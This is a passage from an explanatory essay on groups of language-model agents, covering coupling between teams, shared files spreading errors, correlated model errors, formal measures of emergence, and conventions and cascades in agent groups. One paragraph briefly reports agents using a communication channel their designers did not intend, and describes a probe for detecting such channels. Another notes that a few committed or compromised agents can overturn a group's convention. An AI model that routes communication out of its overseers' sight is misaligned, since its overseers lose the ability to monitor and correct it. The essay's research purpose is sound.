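A large group can be tightly coupled even if every link between teams is weak, because the weights add up. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, therefore measure the degree of coupling by the largest total that any row of the matrix has outside its own block. They study systems that move at random from one state to another, but the matrices have the same form. In the four-agent group, the degree of coupling is 0.02. If 1,000 agents are in teams of two and each gives every outsider a weight of 0.0005, ε is 20 times smaller than in the four-agent group, but the outsiders' weights add up to almost 0.5. Differences between teams then halve every round instead of every 17 rounds.

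Weak links can also decide the final answer. If the agents in team B give each outsider a weight of 0.005 instead of 0.01, and keep the rest for themselves, team B's average after three rounds is only about 1.4 days higher. But in the long run the whole group settles on about 63 days instead of 55, because team A now moves towards B twice as fast as B moves towards A. *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* (1990) reaches the same conclusion for loosely coupled systems in general. Their long-run state is quite sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, which are often hard to measure accurately. An observer can ignore weak links when predicting the next few rounds, but not when predicting where the group will end up.

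The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed, but agents can change how much attention they pay to one another. If the news team in a merger study reports that a regulator has opened a review, a message that would normally get little attention may dominate the filings team's work. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), groups of agents assessed gender stereotypes in workplace scenarios over ten rounds. The data suggest that they influenced one another through the text in the current prompt, not through any lasting internal change. If so, links between agents can also disappear when the harness cuts an old message and return when an agent reopens a file.

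A diagram of who can message whom is weak evidence about coupling. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* separates the information a network makes visible to an agent from the influence each source actually has on the agent's beliefs. Near-decomposability depends on the actual influence, so assessing it requires measuring that influence while the group is running.

### Something that touches every team

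In Simon's account of the economy, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so a table of the flows between them is nearly decomposable. He noted one exception, consumption, which has strong links to most of the other subsystems. He said that this required only a slight change to the idea of decomposability. The change is slight if one can identify the common element and model it separately, but if nobody knows that it is there, the blocks in the table are misleading.

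Shared state can have the same role in a group of agents that consumption has in an economy. Suppose the four agents also have a progress file that always holds the average of their estimates. Each agent gives the file a weight of 0.2 and reduces all its other weights by a fifth. The teams send each other no more messages than before, but the gap between them now halves in fewer than three rounds instead of 17.

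The file can also spread an error to every agent. If it contains an out-of-date figure of 100 days that nobody corrects, the average estimate rises from 55 days to about 95 in ten rounds. Every agent averages correctly, and someone reading a log of their messages could not tell where the error came from.

Agents may also find channels that the designer did not intend, as the OpenAI agents with the shared message board did in July 2026. A designer can look for such a channel by giving one agent a harmless made-up fact and checking whether it appears in another agent's work. If it does, there is a route between them, but a negative result doesn't rule one out, because there may be a route that neither agent used during the test.

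Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that real networks seldom have neat blocks, and proposes splitting the matrix into several, each containing interactions of similar strength. Yang also notes that a system has a different network for each type of interaction, and recommends choosing the type that matters for the problem. With agents, choosing one type can be a mistake, because messages and files both change the same estimates. A chart of either one alone may show separate teams when a chart of both would not.

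Simon expected human organisations to be nearly decomposable partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Context windows similarly limit how much an agent can read, but a single file can reach thousands of agents, and an operator can run many copies of one agent to hold many conversations at once. In another post, *Complex systems*, Little argues that Simon's expectation suits systems that were designed or evolved by selection, but fits a city less well because many of its processes developed separately and affect one another heavily. Groups of agents have designers, who can keep teams apart, but it is cheaper to give every team the same storage, tools and model.

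### Similar models make similar mistakes

The outer walls of Simon's building are perfect insulators. If they leaked heat, a cold night would cool every room at once, without any heat passing between rooms. A shared language model can affect agents in a similar way. Two agents that run on the same model may misread a contract in the same way even if neither can influence the other, so cutting the links between agents would not prevent this.

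Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60% compared with 33%. Agreement above chance is weak evidence that models are alike, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models. But agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for shared company, architecture and size.

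Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Good rankings should produce some of this overlap in the firms' choices, since all the firms had the same job description and some applicants suited it better than others. Even so, the firms' decisions were far from independent, although the firms never communicated.

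One way to express such a loss is as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

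n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

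Kohli deliberately included items that people disagreed on, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. The equivalent figure for human annotators on the same sentences was 5.8 votes.

Other tasks give similar results:

| Study | What the models did | Result |
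|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models answered legal questions | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. |
| *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) | 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems | Voting gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given. |
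| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 3 models made forecasts on 568 questions | Errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. |

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that trading models shared a bias towards optimism even though the researchers asked each one separately. Averaging the models' answers reduces errors that point in different directions, but does not reduce a bias they share.

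Correlations between pairs of models don't fully determine how often the whole group fails at once. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, a different pair of models is wrong on each of the first three questions, and nobody is wrong on the fourth. In another, all three are wrong on the first question, and a different model is the only one wrong on each of the others. In both cases, every model gets half the questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together exactly once, as often as if their errors were independent. But all three fail at once only in the second case.

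Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an excess of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, voting among the models could not have solved those problems, because none of the models answered them correctly.

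Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them if their errors are independent, 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading judgements from the internal states of 15 open-weight models. The measured rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another method it was slightly higher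 across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs of models. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company.

These studies gave every model the same question, but agents in a group often work on different questions with different information. This can make checking useful even when the agents share a model. *Artificial Organisations* describes a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The program enforces this limit, so the third agent cannot get round it by ignoring an instruction. The second agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. This is some evidence that an agent can catch errors made by another agent from the same model family, though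 it relies on the checker's own verdicts. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, and if the writer and the checker misunderstood a source in the same way, the access limits would not have exposed the mistake.

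## Emergence and how it is measured

When agents make the same mistake because they run on similar models, a researcher can find the mistake by studying one of them. Other patterns appear only when agents interact, and people call such a pattern emergent if it is also hard to infer from the individual agents. There are stricter definitions, and a group can be emergent under one but not another. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) compares several formal definitions and describes the question of what emergence is as unresolved.

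### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, starts from two features of emergent phenomena that seem to conflict. Such phenomena arise from underlying processes, yet are somehow autonomous from them, as a tornado is from the air and water molecules in it. To reconcile these features, Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the external conditions and the rules governing the parts, but only by simulation, applying the rules step by step.

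Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A five-cell pattern called the glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off gliders and debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it.

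Weak emergence in this sense does not depend on the observer's intelligence, because even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the system. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that the state must also be compressible, meaning that it can be described much more briefly than by listing what every part is doing. This would exclude a jumble of cells that has no pattern, even if nobody could predict it without simulating it.

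*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) says strong emergence occurs when truths about the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear example. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving research that uses it. The behaviour of AI agents gives no reason to invoke strong emergence, because someone who had the models, the harness code, the random numbers and every outside input could in principle rerun the whole group and get the same behaviour.

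Simon wrote that a complex system is more than the sum of its parts in a pragmatic sense, meaning that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole. A person can therefore be both an "in-principle reductionist" and a "pragmatic holist". An engineer might believe that the agents' code and inputs fully explain what a group does, and still have to run the group to find out what it will do. Simon's standard requires only that the inference be difficult for us, so it is easier to apply than Bedau's, which requires that no shortcut exist. Nobody is likely to prove that for a group of language-model agents.

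### Emergent, unplanned, surprising and harmful

Chalmers also suggests a looser definition, in which a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. One of his examples, which he credits to Hofstadter, is an operating system that overloads at about 35 users although the number 35 is nowhere in its design. This makes "emergent" close to "unplanned". Incident reports also use the word for anything surprising or harmful, but each of these can occur without the others:

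- An operator lets agents choose jobs from a shared list, because in earlier runs they reacted to one another's choices and spread themselves evenly. The even spread is emergent, but the operator planned on it and expected it, and it does no harm.
- An agent uses British spelling because its prompt does. Nobody planned this, but anyone who read the prompt could have predicted it, and it needs only one agent.
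- A mathematician gives a single agent a problem, doubting that it will succeed, and it finds a solution. The result is surprising, but it was the whole purpose of the exercise.
- A criminal tells an agent to delete a company's backups, and it does. This is harmful, but it is exactly what the criminal planned and expected.

To show that a harmful behaviour was emergent, an investigator would have to show that it depended on interaction between the agents, for instance by testing each agent alone on the same inputs. This sense of "emergent" differs from the one in the "emergent abilities" of language models, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

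### Information that no single agent has

One way to measure whether a system is "more than the sum of its parts" is to compare how much information its agents provide about an outcome separately and together. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures this as the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

Suppose agents A and B each toss a fair coin and record the result as 0 or 1. The outcome is whether their bits differ.

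| A's bit | B's bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The four rows are equally likely, so the outcome starts with one bit of uncertainty. Learning that A has a 0 leaves the first two rows, and the chance of "yes" is still one half. Neither A's bit nor B's therefore carries any information about the outcome on its own. Together the two bits determine the outcome, so I(A, B; Y) = 1. This one bit is synergy, information available only from several agents together. Chu and Shen's example of the two connectors that a customer ordered and received has the same structure.

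Now suppose that B copies A's bit, and the outcome is whether A's coin landed on 1. Each agent alone carries one bit about the outcome, and the two together still carry only one. This redundancy makes the group robust, because either agent can fail without any loss of information, whereas in the first example losing one agent loses all of it. If the outcome is again whether the bits differ, the answer is always "no", so the agents' bits provide no information about it.

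Partial information decomposition generalises this by splitting the information from two sources into four parts: redundancy, each source's unique information, and synergy.

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

These are three equations with four unknowns, so a researcher also needs a definition of one of the parts, usually redundancy.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers can test this criterion, but it differs from Bedau's. The XOR function, which tells whether two bits differ, is purely synergistic, yet computing it takes no simulation, and Chalmers cites it as a case where the properties of the whole follow obviously from the parts. Synergy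 therefore shows that an observer has to look at the agents together, but not that the group is hard to predict.

### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups that could not exchange messages. Ten agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

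The game is hard because agents that reason alike change their guesses together. If ten agents always make the same guess, their total is a multiple of ten, so they cannot reach a target of 137. Their total jumps between 130 and 140 unless some of them settle on 13 and others on 14. In 7,150 preliminary games, each additional group member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

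1. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended starting with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
2. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
3. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

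The measures are time-delayed: they ask what the guesses in one round reveal about the next. The first, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, takes every pair of agents and estimates the synergy in their current guesses about the pair's next guesses. The second, the practical criterion, uses the group's error V, the difference between its total and the target:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

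Here X_{k,t} is agent k's guess in round t minus an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each is added up separately. Redundancy can hide synergy in this measure, because if all ten agents share a piece of information, the sum counts it ten times. A third measure, I₃, is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error.

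Most games were short, so Riedl classified each guess as high or low and compared the results with those from shuffled data.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above zero | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. All three conditions showed some emergence by the first two measures, although the evidence from the practical criterion comes from a small shift across many groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% level, so an operator could not use it to determine whether a particular group was emergent.

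I₃ separates the conditions more clearly. The agents' guesses jointly predicted where the group was heading only in the theory-of-mind groups. Three agents predicted this no better than the best pair among them, which suggests that each agent was adjusting to the group's overall error and that larger coalitions had not formed. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they were thinking about others. The particular personas a group received made no detectable difference.

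None of this made the groups significantly more successful overall. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that agents need to share a goal and contribute different things towards it. The instruction to think about others may have helped by increasing synergy early in the game, but the estimated gain was about three percentage points and could be zero.

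Other models gave mixed results. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents succeeded in at most 14% of games and mostly swung between too high and too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups succeeded in 60% of plain games, 75% with personas and 71% with theory of mind. Qwen3 agents got stuck in their own reasoning when the feedback seemed contradictory. If 8 had been too low and 9 too high, an agent might reread the instructions repeatedly without concluding that the other agents had changed their guesses. Telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering made the experiments more reliable.

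The game requires complementary guesses, which makes it a good test of synergy but a poor guide to how often synergy arises in ordinary work. Riedl did not try to show that a group beats a single agent, and the pair test cannot detect synergy that needs three or more agents. The agents could interact only through the shared feedback, so the experiment does not cover groups whose agents talk to each other, in which [leaders and conventions can emerge].

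### When a group-level description is enough

Observers often coarse-grain a system by replacing the states of all the agents with a few group-level quantities, such as each team's average estimate. The resulting description is self-sufficient if looking at individual agents would not improve predictions of those quantities.

The mathematics is clearest for Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Suppose a gas has 40 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If 30 molecules are on the left, the chance that one moves from left to right is q × 30/40, whichever 30 they are. Predicting the number on the left therefore requires knowing only the current number.

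A chain with this property is lumpable. More exactly, it is strongly lumpable if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. In the gas, a group contains all the arrangements with the same number of molecules on the left.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare such descriptions to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b and not on what individual electrons are doing. They define three ways in which a group-level process Z can be self-contained, relative to the detailed process X beneath it:

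- Informational closure means that the full history of X predicts the future of Z no better than the history of Z does.
- Causal closure concerns which differences in the past matter for Z's future. One can sort histories of X into classes that give the same forecast for Z, and do the same with histories of Z. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes match.
- Computational closure compares the classes for predicting Z from its own history with those for predicting X from its own history. Z is computationally closed if merging classes of the second kind yields the first.

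Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They show that both imply computational closure for coarse-grainings of the system's current state, but computational closure does not imply either one. They also prove that a system has causally closed levels exactly when its predictive classes are strongly lumpable.

The two teams of two agents that average one another's estimates of a project's length meet the condition for self-sufficiency exactly. Let a be team A's average and b team B's. Adding the update rules for A1 and A2 and halving the result gives

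a(t+1) = 0.49 A1 + 0.49 A2 + 0.01 B1 + 0.01 B2 = 0.98 a(t) + 0.02 b(t)

and in the same way b(t+1) = 0.02 a(t) + 0.98 b(t). The individual estimates have dropped out. Starting from averages of 30 and 80 days, the next averages are 31 and 79, whether team B's members began at 60 and 100 or both at 80. The weights also form a strongly lumpable Markov chain if one reads them as probabilities, because A1 and A2 each give team B a total of 0.02.

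Those equal totals are not enough for averages. Suppose A1 gives B1 a weight of 0.02 and B2 nothing. A1's total for team B is unchanged, but team A's next average is 30.8 if B1 and B2 start at 60 and 100, and 31 if both start at 80. The averages are self-sufficient only if each team's members together give the same weight to every member of any one team. The original weights are symmetric, so they meet both conditions.

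Self-sufficiency does not require weak links between teams. If every agent gives a weight of 0.43 to its own estimate and 0.19 to each of the others, the equation a(t+1) = 0.62 a(t) + 0.38 b(t) is just as exact. In a nearly decomposable system, teammates soon agree, so a team's average describes its members too. The averages do not predict everything of interest, such as whether B1's own estimate will pass the 80-day threshold for an alert.

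These averages are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because the formula 50 × 0.96^t gives the gap between the teams after t rounds without simulation. *Emergence* (2025) likewise finds it unclear how the three kinds of closure relate to emergence understood as novelty. A self-sufficient description can even be empty, as with a stream of pure noise, which Rosas and colleagues note is informationally closed because nothing else in the system helps to predict it.

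Self-sufficient descriptions can save a great deal of computing. For example, a model of refugees moving between camps can simulate the number of people in each camp instead of each person, if people in the same camp are interchangeable. Language-model agents usually aren't interchangeable when their context windows hold different histories, so a group-level description of them is likely to be approximate at best.

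### How much depends on the choice of measure

The main objection to measures of emergence is that their results depend on choices the data do not settle. Riedl and Rosas accept that their theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, over what period to predict it, or how to define redundancy.

The coin example shows that measured synergy depends on the choice of variables. One could describe the pair by A's bit and a record of whether the two bits differ, instead of by A's bit and B's bit. This description contains the same information, but the record alone gives the outcome, so the synergy disappears. The problem is less serious for agents than for neurons, because agents are natural parts to choose, but one must still choose which outcome to measure.

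The definition of redundancy also matters. A common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose two agents each hold an independent bit, and the outcome Y is the pair of bits. This definition gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information, although intuitively each agent contributes one bit of its own and there is no synergy.

This affects Riedl's pair test, where the outcome is both agents' next guesses. Two agents that ignored each other and followed their own habits could appear synergistic. Both definitions of redundancy that Riedl used have this flaw. Riedl calls the definition above conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but by the three equations, overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy. Comparison with shuffled data reduces the problem but may not remove it, because a shuffle that reorders the rounds for all the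 agents together also disrupts each agent's own habits.

Riedl's robustness checks show how far the choices can change the result. These are the p-values for synergy between pairs:

| Version of the test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of guess, time trends removed | highly significant | highly significant | 0.099 |
| Three levels, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
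| Three levels, behaviour of simple binary-search agents removed | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

The last version reverses the pattern, and only the theory of mind condition shows significant synergy. Riedl prefers this version as the stricter test because it removes what agents would do without coordinating. That argument is reasonable, but readers who each saw only one row of the table could draw opposite conclusions.

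A better definition may not solve this. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, information about a two-part outcome adds up step by step, and relabelling the data changes nothing. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) argues that with three or more sources, requiring the parts to sum to the total is incompatible with synergy. In an example from *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), four established measures classify all of each source's information as redundant, while two others classify all of it as unique.

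Measures that avoid this decomposition also require choices. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi compare how strongly a system's current state determines its next state in a detailed and a coarse-grained description. They call it causal emergence when the coarse description scores higher. Suppose one of four agents has a job. If A, B or C has it, the next holder is chosen at random from that trio, while D always keeps it. If the job starts with each agent equally often, its current position gives 0.81 bits of information about its next one. If we track only whether the trio or D has the job, and each starts with it half the time, the figure is 1 bit. The gain comes from the change in starting probabilities. If the trio still starts with the job three-quarters of the time, the coarse description also scores 0.81 bits.

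*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) adds that this approach requires knowing the detailed dynamics and choosing the coarse-graining in advance, and that some choices give ambiguous results. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reported the effect in more than a dozen independent measures and found it fairly insensitive to the starting probabilities. This agreement is some evidence that causal emergence is not a quirk of one formula, although it was found in a simple model system with very uncertain transitions.

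The objection is decisive against a bare claim that a group "is emergent", but weaker against a comparison between groups in which the researcher fixes the parts, outcome and measure beforehand and changes one thing at random. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting each of these choices with at least one alternative, and checking the method on cases with known answers, such as XOR. Riedl's I₃ result is the most secure by this standard because it uses ordinary mutual information, which needs no definition of redundancy, and because the persona and theory-of-mind conditions differed only in the instruction to think about others. The result shows that adding this instruction made the group's next error more predictable from its members' guesses. This is a narrower claim than saying the group became more than the sum of its parts.

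## Leaders, roles and conventions that nobody designed

The agents in Riedl's guessing game could react only to a shared total. Agents that interact directly can also settle on common habits, divide up work and start taking instructions from one member, even if no designer gave the group a rule or a leader. The simplest experiments use pairs of agents and letters of the alphabet.

### The naming game

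In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five turns, including its partners' choices. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, and agents earn nothing for agreement across the group.

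The groups still converged on a single letter, by about the fifteenth round for those built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later for those built on the older Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this emergence because purely local incentives produced a group-wide pattern with no central authority. This sense of emergence is looser than Bedau's and doesn't require synergy.

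Agents mostly repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. In tests with two letters to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent did so 99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively. These habits can't produce a consensus by themselves. If one agent chooses Q, the other chooses M, and both then switch, the number of agents on each letter stays the same. A group can reach agreement only through exceptions to these habits and through what agents do once their records are longer.

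### A bias that appears in the third turn

The exceptions also help determine which letter a group settles on. With no record to go on, the Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, consistent with no preference between M and Q. Yet groups of these agents settled on M more often than on Q. The average chance of choosing M was 48.7% after one turn and 56.3% after two.

The agent's responses to different records show where the difference comes from:

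| What happened in the first two turns | Agent started with Q | Agent started with M |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches: chance of going back to the first letter | 45% | 85% |
| A match, then a mismatch: chance of keeping the letter | 6% | 16% |
| Two matches: chance of keeping the letter | 99% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ because the agent returns to M more readily than to Q and gives M up less readily. Other agents then meet M more often in successful turns, which makes them more likely to choose it too.

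The agents therefore have a bias that doesn't show in their first choice. A tester could find it by giving a single agent the right two-turn records, without running a group. The group determines which records agents end up with, and turns a modest preference into near-unanimity. Developers often check a model for bias by asking it a question with no history, and that test would have missed this bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents also had no detectable preference in their first choice among ten letters, yet their groups favoured some letters over others.

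### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other one. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed agents, and otherwise stayed in a mixed state.

The number of committed agents needed to change a group's convention varied widely. One was enough in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, or 2% of the group, while a group of Llama 2 agents needed a 67% majority. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. The letter that groups tended to favour was harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 groups that started with a consensus on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three turns instead of five, and an agent with a shorter memory may be easier to sway. Still,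 one stubborn or compromised agent may be enough to change what a group does.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise the main objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, arguing that the models may have read about such games in training and be repeating what they read. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. They also point out that after a match the program narrows an agent's options to the matching letter, which makes later matches on that letter more likely.

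In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every response was one player. An agent that follows the textbook advice for two players keeps using its first successful letter, which would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. A memorised strategy also wouldn't explain why groups favour M over Q, or why they give up an established letter under pressure from a few agents. The narrowing rule doesn't explain these results either, because it treats all letters alike.

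The reply is convincing about the group-level results. The objection still counts against using the experiment to learn about people, because the agents' individual habits may well come from textbooks. It counts much less against studying groups of AI agents, since the agents that companies deploy were trained on the same textbooks.

The reply does not show how far the result extends beyond letters. The options were equally good, partners met at random, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. In real work, some options are better than others and agents usually have regular partners.

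### How a few claims attract most of the work

When agents share a large task, they have to choose which of the group's ideas to pursue. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied these choices across more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. The tasks involved programming, planning, reasoning and answering questions. The groups used seven topologies, including chains, stars and a network in which every agent could reach every other. All the agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools.

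Venkatesh and Cui break each run into claims and events. A claim is one piece of reasoning, such as a proposed fix for a bug. An event is a step in which an agent delegates a subtask, revises a claim, contradicts one, or merges several into one. A cascade is all the activity that stems from one initial claim.

Most cascades were small, but the largest had 1,320 events. The sizes of the larger ones fit a truncated power law:

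P(x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/x_c)

Here x is the number of events, α sets how quickly cascades become rarer as they get bigger, and x_c is roughly the size at which limits such as token budgets start to cut growth short. For whole cascades α was 2.22, so well below the cutoff, a cascade of exactly 100 events is about 4.7 times as common as one of exactly 200. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large cascades are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, so they matter for forecasts. The exponents for particular kinds of event ranged from 2.16 for contradictions to 2.71 for merges.

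The paper reports that the exponents stay between 2 and 3 across tasks and topologies, but five of the 64 values in its detailed breakdown fall outside that range, which is a minor problem. The larger problem is that the values are too regular. Moving from a chain to a star lowers the exponent by exactly 0.16 for every kind of event and every type of task, and moving from a chain to a mesh lowers it by exactly 0.30. The paper presents the values as separate fits, but separate fits to noisy data would not normally give differences that match to two decimal places in all 16 cases. The numbers may come from a smoothing formula. Until somebody reproduces them, the paper's other figures also deserve some caution.

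Venkatesh and Cui explain the large cascades by reinforced routing, which works like this:

1. Some claims get a few early responses, perhaps by luck.
2. An agent deciding what to work on next picks claim i with probability x_i^β / Σ_j x_j^β, where x_i is the number of events that have already built on that claim.
3. The agent's response raises the claim's count.
4. The next agent is therefore more likely to pick the same claim.

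The exponent β sets how strongly past activity attracts new activity. Suppose three claims have counts of 1, 2 and 5. If β is 0, each has a one-in-three chance of being next. If β is 1, the chances are 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. If β is 2, they are about 3%, 13% and 83%. Under the formula as written, a claim with a count of zero has no chance of being next, so a new claim needs a small starting value.

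The data fit this account. Claims with more past activity attracted more new activity, especially in larger groups. But the same pattern could also appear if agents ignored popularity, because a claim that many subtasks depend on would keep attracting work anyway. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inflating the visible activity of randomly chosen claims and checking whether agents then worked on those claims more.

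### Busy agents and missing merges

Agents whose claims attract early responses tend to stay at the centre of the work. The most active tenth of agents did 21% of the work in groups of 32 and 29% in groups of 512. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one agent does everything, rose from 0.25 to 0.39. The paper calls the most active agents "intellectual elites", which is a strong term for a tenth of the group doing less than a third of the work. The agents began with identical abilities, so differences in ability can't explain the inequality. Topology explains some of it, because an agent that the designer places at the centre of a star network is busy as a result of its position.

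Merging did not keep up with this growth. Merges made up 19% of events in a cascade of median size but only 8% in the largest 1% of cascades, where delegations and contradictions together made up 79%. Doubling the number of agents made the largest cascade about 80% bigger but the largest merge only about a third bigger. No merge in the data combined more than 33 claims.

Venkatesh and Cui suggest this is because a delegation or a contradiction creates new claims for others to respond to, while a merge only closes existing ones. In the merger example, ten agents could easily open ten lines of inquiry into a deal, but someone would have to read all ten to notice that the June deadline conflicts with the autumn review.

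Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. This alone doesn't show that too little merging caused the failures, because a hard problem could produce both long arguments and wrong answers.

### Forcing a merge

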